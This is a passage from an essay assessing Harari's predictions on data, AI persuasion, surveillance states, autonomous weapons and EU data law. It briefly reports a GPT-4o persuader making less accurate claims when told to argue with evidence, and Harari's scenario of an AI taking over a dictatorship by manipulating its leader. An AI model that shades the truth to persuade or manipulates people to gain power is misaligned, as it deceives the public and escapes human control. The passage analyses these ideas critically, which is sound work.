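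Personal data can also show a campaign whom to approach, a benefit that none of these experiments measured. The petition experiments moved mainly people who already supported the cause. A campaign that can find its inactive supporters could send them all the same message and still gain a lot. Harari's hypothetical about Facebook and the undecided voters of Pennsylvania relies partly on this kind of targeting. The ICO letter describes a real case, in which AggregateIQ, a firm linked to Cambridge Analytica, sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed and targeted them accordingly. The strongest reason to worry about data in politics may thus be a fairly old-fashioned one, since parties have always kept lists of likely supporters.

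### Judging when the evidence is inconclusive

Allan McCay's objection to Harari, which concerns the decisions themselves, comes from David Hodgson (1939–2012), an appeal judge in New South Wales who also wrote philosophy. As McCay explains, Hodgson thought that people reason in two ways. In logic and mathematics, they follow rules to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. In "plausible reasoning", the reasons are inconclusive and often of different kinds, so somebody has to judge. Suppose you have promised to help a friend this evening but would rather have dinner with somebody you find attractive. There is no rule for how much desire outweighs how much duty. A judge is in a similar position when deciding whom to believe after witnesses contradict one another and the documents.

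Hodgson argued that we do this by consciously experiencing the situation as a whole. Each whole is unique, and rules apply only to classes of things, so no rule could determine our response. If he was right, a machine without consciousness lacks an ability that scientists, architects and social workers use all the time. McCay suggests that even algorithms that dominated us might still need us to do this work. He doesn't set out to defend Hodgson's theory, and he admits that his argument offers no reassurance if machines become conscious.

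The weak point is the step from uniqueness to the absence of rules. A chess program constantly encounters positions that nobody has ever played, and it handles them well by applying general methods to their particular features. Hodgson also accepted that an unconscious algorithm might lie beneath our conscious judgements. He thought this unlikely, because evolution would hardly have favoured consciousness if it did nothing. But consciousness could be useful in humans without being the only way to make such judgements. McCay's more modest version of the argument, that plausible reasoning is merely very hard for machines and will delay them for a long time, can be tested.

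Fact-checking is a fair test of machine judgement, because sources often conflict and the checker has to decide which to believe, as a judge does with witnesses. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, search the web and rate the accuracy of 466,769 chatbot claims from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers rated some of the same claims, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. Nobody has shown that the model is conscious, so a machine can apparently do at least some plausible reasoning without consciousness. But many of the claims were probably easy to look up, and the comparison took the humans' ratings as the standard, so it can't show that the machine judges better than they do.

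Writing in 2022, before ChatGPT, Narayanan also doubted that AI would get very far soon. She rejected Elon Musk's 2020 prediction that AI would be vastly smarter than humans within five years, and she was right that this wouldn't happen by 2025. But she also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that machines with cognitive autonomy were "stuff of science fiction" for the foreseeable future, and that claim has held up poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study of debaters that an AI debating system described in 2021 could not match professionals, whereas the newer models beat elite ones. AI agents now also write and test software with little supervision. People still choose the tasks, but the agents decide how to do them. Narayanan's point about emotions and context doesn't depend on her forecast and has held up better.

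A machine that can weigh evidence may not do so when it has another job. In the 2025 experiments, a different version of GPT-4o was one of the persuaders. When instructed to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Human advocates also stretch the evidence, which is one reason courts have judges as well as lawyers. Anyone who hands a decision to a machine therefore has to ask both how well it can reason and what its owner has told it to achieve.

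Fact-checking is also easier than Hodgson's hardest case, the choice between duty and desire. A patient might have to choose between a risky operation that might give her ten more years and going home to two fairly good ones. A machine may predict both outcomes better than her surgeon can, and a digital twin might predict which she will choose. The machine could also recommend one, but unlike a factual claim, its recommendation can't be checked against a correct answer, so no success rate could show her that she ought to follow it.

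## Digital dictatorship and the rules Harari asked for

A government can penalise people without understanding their feelings, as in Anthony's example of compulsory medical data. Harari's warning that centralised data-processing systems are "the highway to digital dictatorship" could therefore be right even if his forecast about feelings is wrong.

Harari told Anthony that regulating data should be a priority for politicians. He said people have thousands of years of experience regulating land and a couple of centuries regulating industry, "but we don't know how to regulate data". *21 Lessons* explains that data is harder to regulate because anybody can copy it and send it across the world in a moment, while land stays in one place. A government can break up a large estate by giving away the fields, but a company that gives away its data can still keep a copy.

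Harari exaggerated our ignorance, though. Several European countries passed data protection laws in the 1970s, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, a few months before the profile appeared.

### How a digital dictatorship would work

*Five steps from Davos to digital dystopia* (Lloyd Parry, 2018) reports Harari's view that the people who own the data control "the future of life itself". But owning data doesn't make anyone a dictator, because a dictatorship also needs the power to punish people or shut them out of things they need. A supermarket, for example, can link your purchases to your name, but it can't send you to prison.

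Harari gives a real example in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview for a Romanian news site about *Nexus*. Iran requires women to cover their hair in public, which used to be difficult to enforce. Now, he says, cameras with facial recognition can spot a woman driving her own car without a hijab, and the state can immediately confiscate the car. Other records connect the camera data to a person or a vehicle, and the police enforce the law. Romania's communist secret police, by contrast, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers but couldn't watch everyone all the time.

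Harari's most frightening example, in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), is an imagined future North Korea where everybody wears a bracelet that measures blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity. You clap and smile at the leader's speech, but the bracelet detects that you are angry, and the next day you are in the gulag. This would require a machine that can read emotions, which Narayanan thinks may be impossible. But an inaccurate bracelet might still suit a dictator because everyone would fear it, even if he imprisoned many loyal citizens and learned little about his real enemies.

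The person with the data could also be abroad. Harari asks what will happen to a country's politics when somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knows the medical history, affairs and corrupt dealings of every politician, judge and journalist in it. He calls such a country a "data colony", which a foreign power can control without sending soldiers, because accurate records are enough for blackmail.

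### Criticising liberalism without helping its enemies

Harari told Anthony that he wanted to go beyond the liberal order, whereas its nationalist and religious enemies "don't want to go forward but back". But he could not stop those enemies from using his criticisms for their own purposes.

The Russian edition of *21 Lessons* shows how hard this was in practice. Its chapter on post-truth began with Donald Trump's statements instead of Vladimir Putin's falsehoods about the annexation of Crimea, which opened the original. Leonid Bershidsky, in the Moscow Times, called the decision cowardice, and Nettanel Slyomovics, in Haaretz, accused Harari of sacrificing the liberal ideas he claimed to represent. In his defence, Harari cited the threat of censorship and pointed out that the book was still very critical of Putin's regime without naming names. That is a reasonable defence of leaving out the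 Putin example but a weaker one of the substitution, because the Russian chapter on political lying now opened with an example that Russia's government could be happy with.

### Would AI strengthen dictators or threaten them?

In 2018 Harari expected AI to favour dictatorships. In an essay for the Atlantic, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, he argues that AI can process enormous amounts of information in one place, and that machine learning works better with more data. He told Spotmedia that the Soviet Union did worse than the United States partly because central officials couldn't analyse all the information that reached them. If AI does that work, centralised government might become more efficient than decentralised government.

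But Harari also thinks dictators have reason to fear AI. Autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates, and one who gives AIs too much power might become their puppet. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* points out that a dictator can't send an AI to the gulag. An AI trying to take over the United States might have to overcome Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies, while in a dictatorship it would only have to manipulate "a single paranoid individual".

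These two arguments are compatible. AI could give a dictator more power over his people while making him more vulnerable to the AI itself, perhaps through the same system. Harari said at Davos that Stalin's state watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else. An AI that did this for a modern dictator would protect him from his generals, but he would then depend on it to decide which generals to trust.

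Harari's history is a little selective. He says no democratic revolution toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier. But Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator he mentions in the same interview, fell in 1989 after mass protests, though only once the army had changed sides. Harari's confidence in democracies also depends on their institutions staying independent of one another. If Congress, the courts and the newspapers all relied on the same company's AI, they would be a much weaker defence against it.

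Nobody can yet test the prediction about takeovers, because no dictator has handed an AI that much power. But researchers have tested whether AI helps autocrats control their people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined facial recognition in China. According to MIT News, they used data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, and almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, the local government bought significantly more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the next quarter, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

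This is good evidence that surveillance helps autocrats, though it concerns protests, not how long a regime lasts. Some of the decline might reflect less reporting of protests, since the researchers counted incidents that reached the news.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, are more doubtful about how much control AI provides. They cite China Dissent Monitor data showing that public dissent in China has continued to rise even as surveillance has grown. In 2022, protests against the Covid lockdowns spread for months despite heavy censorship, and ended with crowds criticising the national leadership. People still protest about unpaid wages and seized land, because surveillance doesn't resolve those grievances. This is compatible with the earlier result, since facial recognition could prevent some protests while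 other causes produce more of them. Carrozza and colleagues accept that there might have been even more dissent without it.

They also argue that AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China had neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations long before it had facial recognition. A government without such a network can now buy part of the system ready-made. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study which found that at least 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on "smart-city" surveillance with AI. Mauritius, long one of the continent's steadier democracies, spent $456 million, or about $360 per person. But these figures only measure purchases, and police can use a camera network to catch burglars as well as dissidents.

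Democracies have some of the same weaknesses. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They used audits, official documents and investigative reports to trace each system from conception to its current state. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak regulation and largely nominal human supervision, in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary significantly with the kind of regime.

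Six cases, chosen partly because documents were available, can't show how common such abuses are. But they do raise a problem for Harari's advice against concentrating data in too few hands. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems could also enable authoritarian practices, because responsibility was spread among so many agencies and companies that it was hard to hold any of them accountable. Dispersing data may therefore do little good unless somebody is responsible for how each part of the system uses it.

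### The companies that already have the data

Narayanan's objections to Harari are political as well as scientific. In Current Affairs she argues that he presents the triumph of algorithms as humanity's fate, and so diverts attention from "the unchecked power of the tech industry". She prefers the work of Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist who describes "surveillance capitalism", a business model in which companies monitor people online and influence their behaviour for profit. Narayanan says that Google invented this model and Facebook perfected it, and that people can fight it because it is a human invention.

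Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist whose reporting helped expose the Cambridge Analytica affair, reached the opposite judgement. In The Nerve, introducing her October 2026 event with Harari and Ressa, she calls herself "pretty sceptical of AI doomers" but writes that when she interviewed Harari in 2015, he had "correctly diagnosed the threat Silicon Valley posed". Her opinion deserves some weight because she has investigated these companies, but a remark in an introduction is not a full assessment of his predictions.

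Harari does discuss harm that companies have already done. He told Spotmedia that Facebook's algorithms contributed to a massacre by spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. He said that, by Facebook's own estimate, its software had automatically played 53% of the videos people watched there. But he treats this mainly as a lesson about AI that makes its own decisions, while Zuboff would probably treat it as a lesson about a company that profits from keeping people on its site.

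Narayanan's objection is therefore stronger against Harari's recent interviews than against what Harari told Anthony, when he was mostly worried about people who control data. In October, The Nerve took its headline from Harari's remark that "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human". If you accept this, you may well worry less about the humans who run the companies.

### An agreement on autonomous weapons

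The first remedy Harari offered Anthony was an international agreement against producing autonomous weapons. Countries were already discussing one in 2018 but still haven't reached it. The ordinary laws of war apply to these weapons, so attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, but no treaty specifically requires a human to make the decision to kill.

The latest United Nations talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The countries at the talks instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and did not commit to making it binding. Activists say that armies in a few conflicts have already deployed drones that can strike targets independently,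 though their use is not widespread.

The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so one country can block the rest. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

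The countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Harari's remedy depends on rivals like these agreeing. Harari said at Davos that every country says it doesn't want killer robots but must build them first because it can't trust its rivals. A treaty without the main military powers might make the weapons less respectable, but it would not end the race to build them.

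### Laws on data and AI

Governments, especially in the EU, have done much more about Harari's second remedy, national laws on the ownership and use of data. The GDPR requires companies and public bodies to have a legal basis for using personal data, and sets stricter rules for data on health, genetics and political opinions. It also restricts decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, when a machine makes them alone. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

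The GDPR gives people rights over their data but not ownership of it. Ownership would be awkward because your genetic data also reveals something about your brother, so it isn't clear why you alone should be able to sell it.

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025:

- **Manipulation.** The ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause them significant harm.
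- **Social scoring.** Nobody may rate people on their behaviour or character and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did.
- **Reading emotions at work and in schools.** Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

The ban on reading emotions would stop an employer from using Harari's bracelet, but not a shop or a political campaign. The ban on manipulation is also narrower than it sounds. If the clinic repeated its job offer to Leila after a bad shift, she would have trouble showing that this had impaired her judgement and caused her significant harm.

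National authorities enforce the bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

These laws restrain companies better than governments, though Harari warns about both. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defence or national security, and each member country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The GDPR also lets governments use health data for public health if a law provides safeguards. The government in Anthony's example might therefore be able to collect the medical data legally, though it would find it harder to justify punishing people for their genes.

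China's personal data law, in force since 2021, resembles the GDPR in many respects. But Chinese state bodies can use people's data without telling them if telling them would interfere with official duties. A data law protects people from their government only if a court or regulator can enforce it against that government.

### Control over your own data

Finally, Harari urged individuals to ask what control they have over the data on their phones. EU law gives them quite a lot on paper. They can ask a company for a copy of their data, have it corrected, have it deleted in many cases, or take it to a competitor. Since September 2025, the Data Act has also let users of connected devices, such as fitness watches, obtain the data these devices produce and share it with other companies. Phones also let people refuse an app access to their location or camera.

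Such choices don't protect people from data that others collect. An American driver can't opt out of number-plate cameras, and an Iranian woman can't ask the police to delete her photograph. People also can't control what others reveal. Leila could erase everything on her phone, but a company with the records of thousands of other nurses could still make a fair guess about her from her age and job.

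In the essay that Democracy Digest quotes, Harari says that "the most important contribution you can make" is to help prevent too much data from being concentrated in too few hands, though he admits that this will not be easy. People can hardly do it through their phone settings, and most could contribute only by voting or campaigning for stronger laws.
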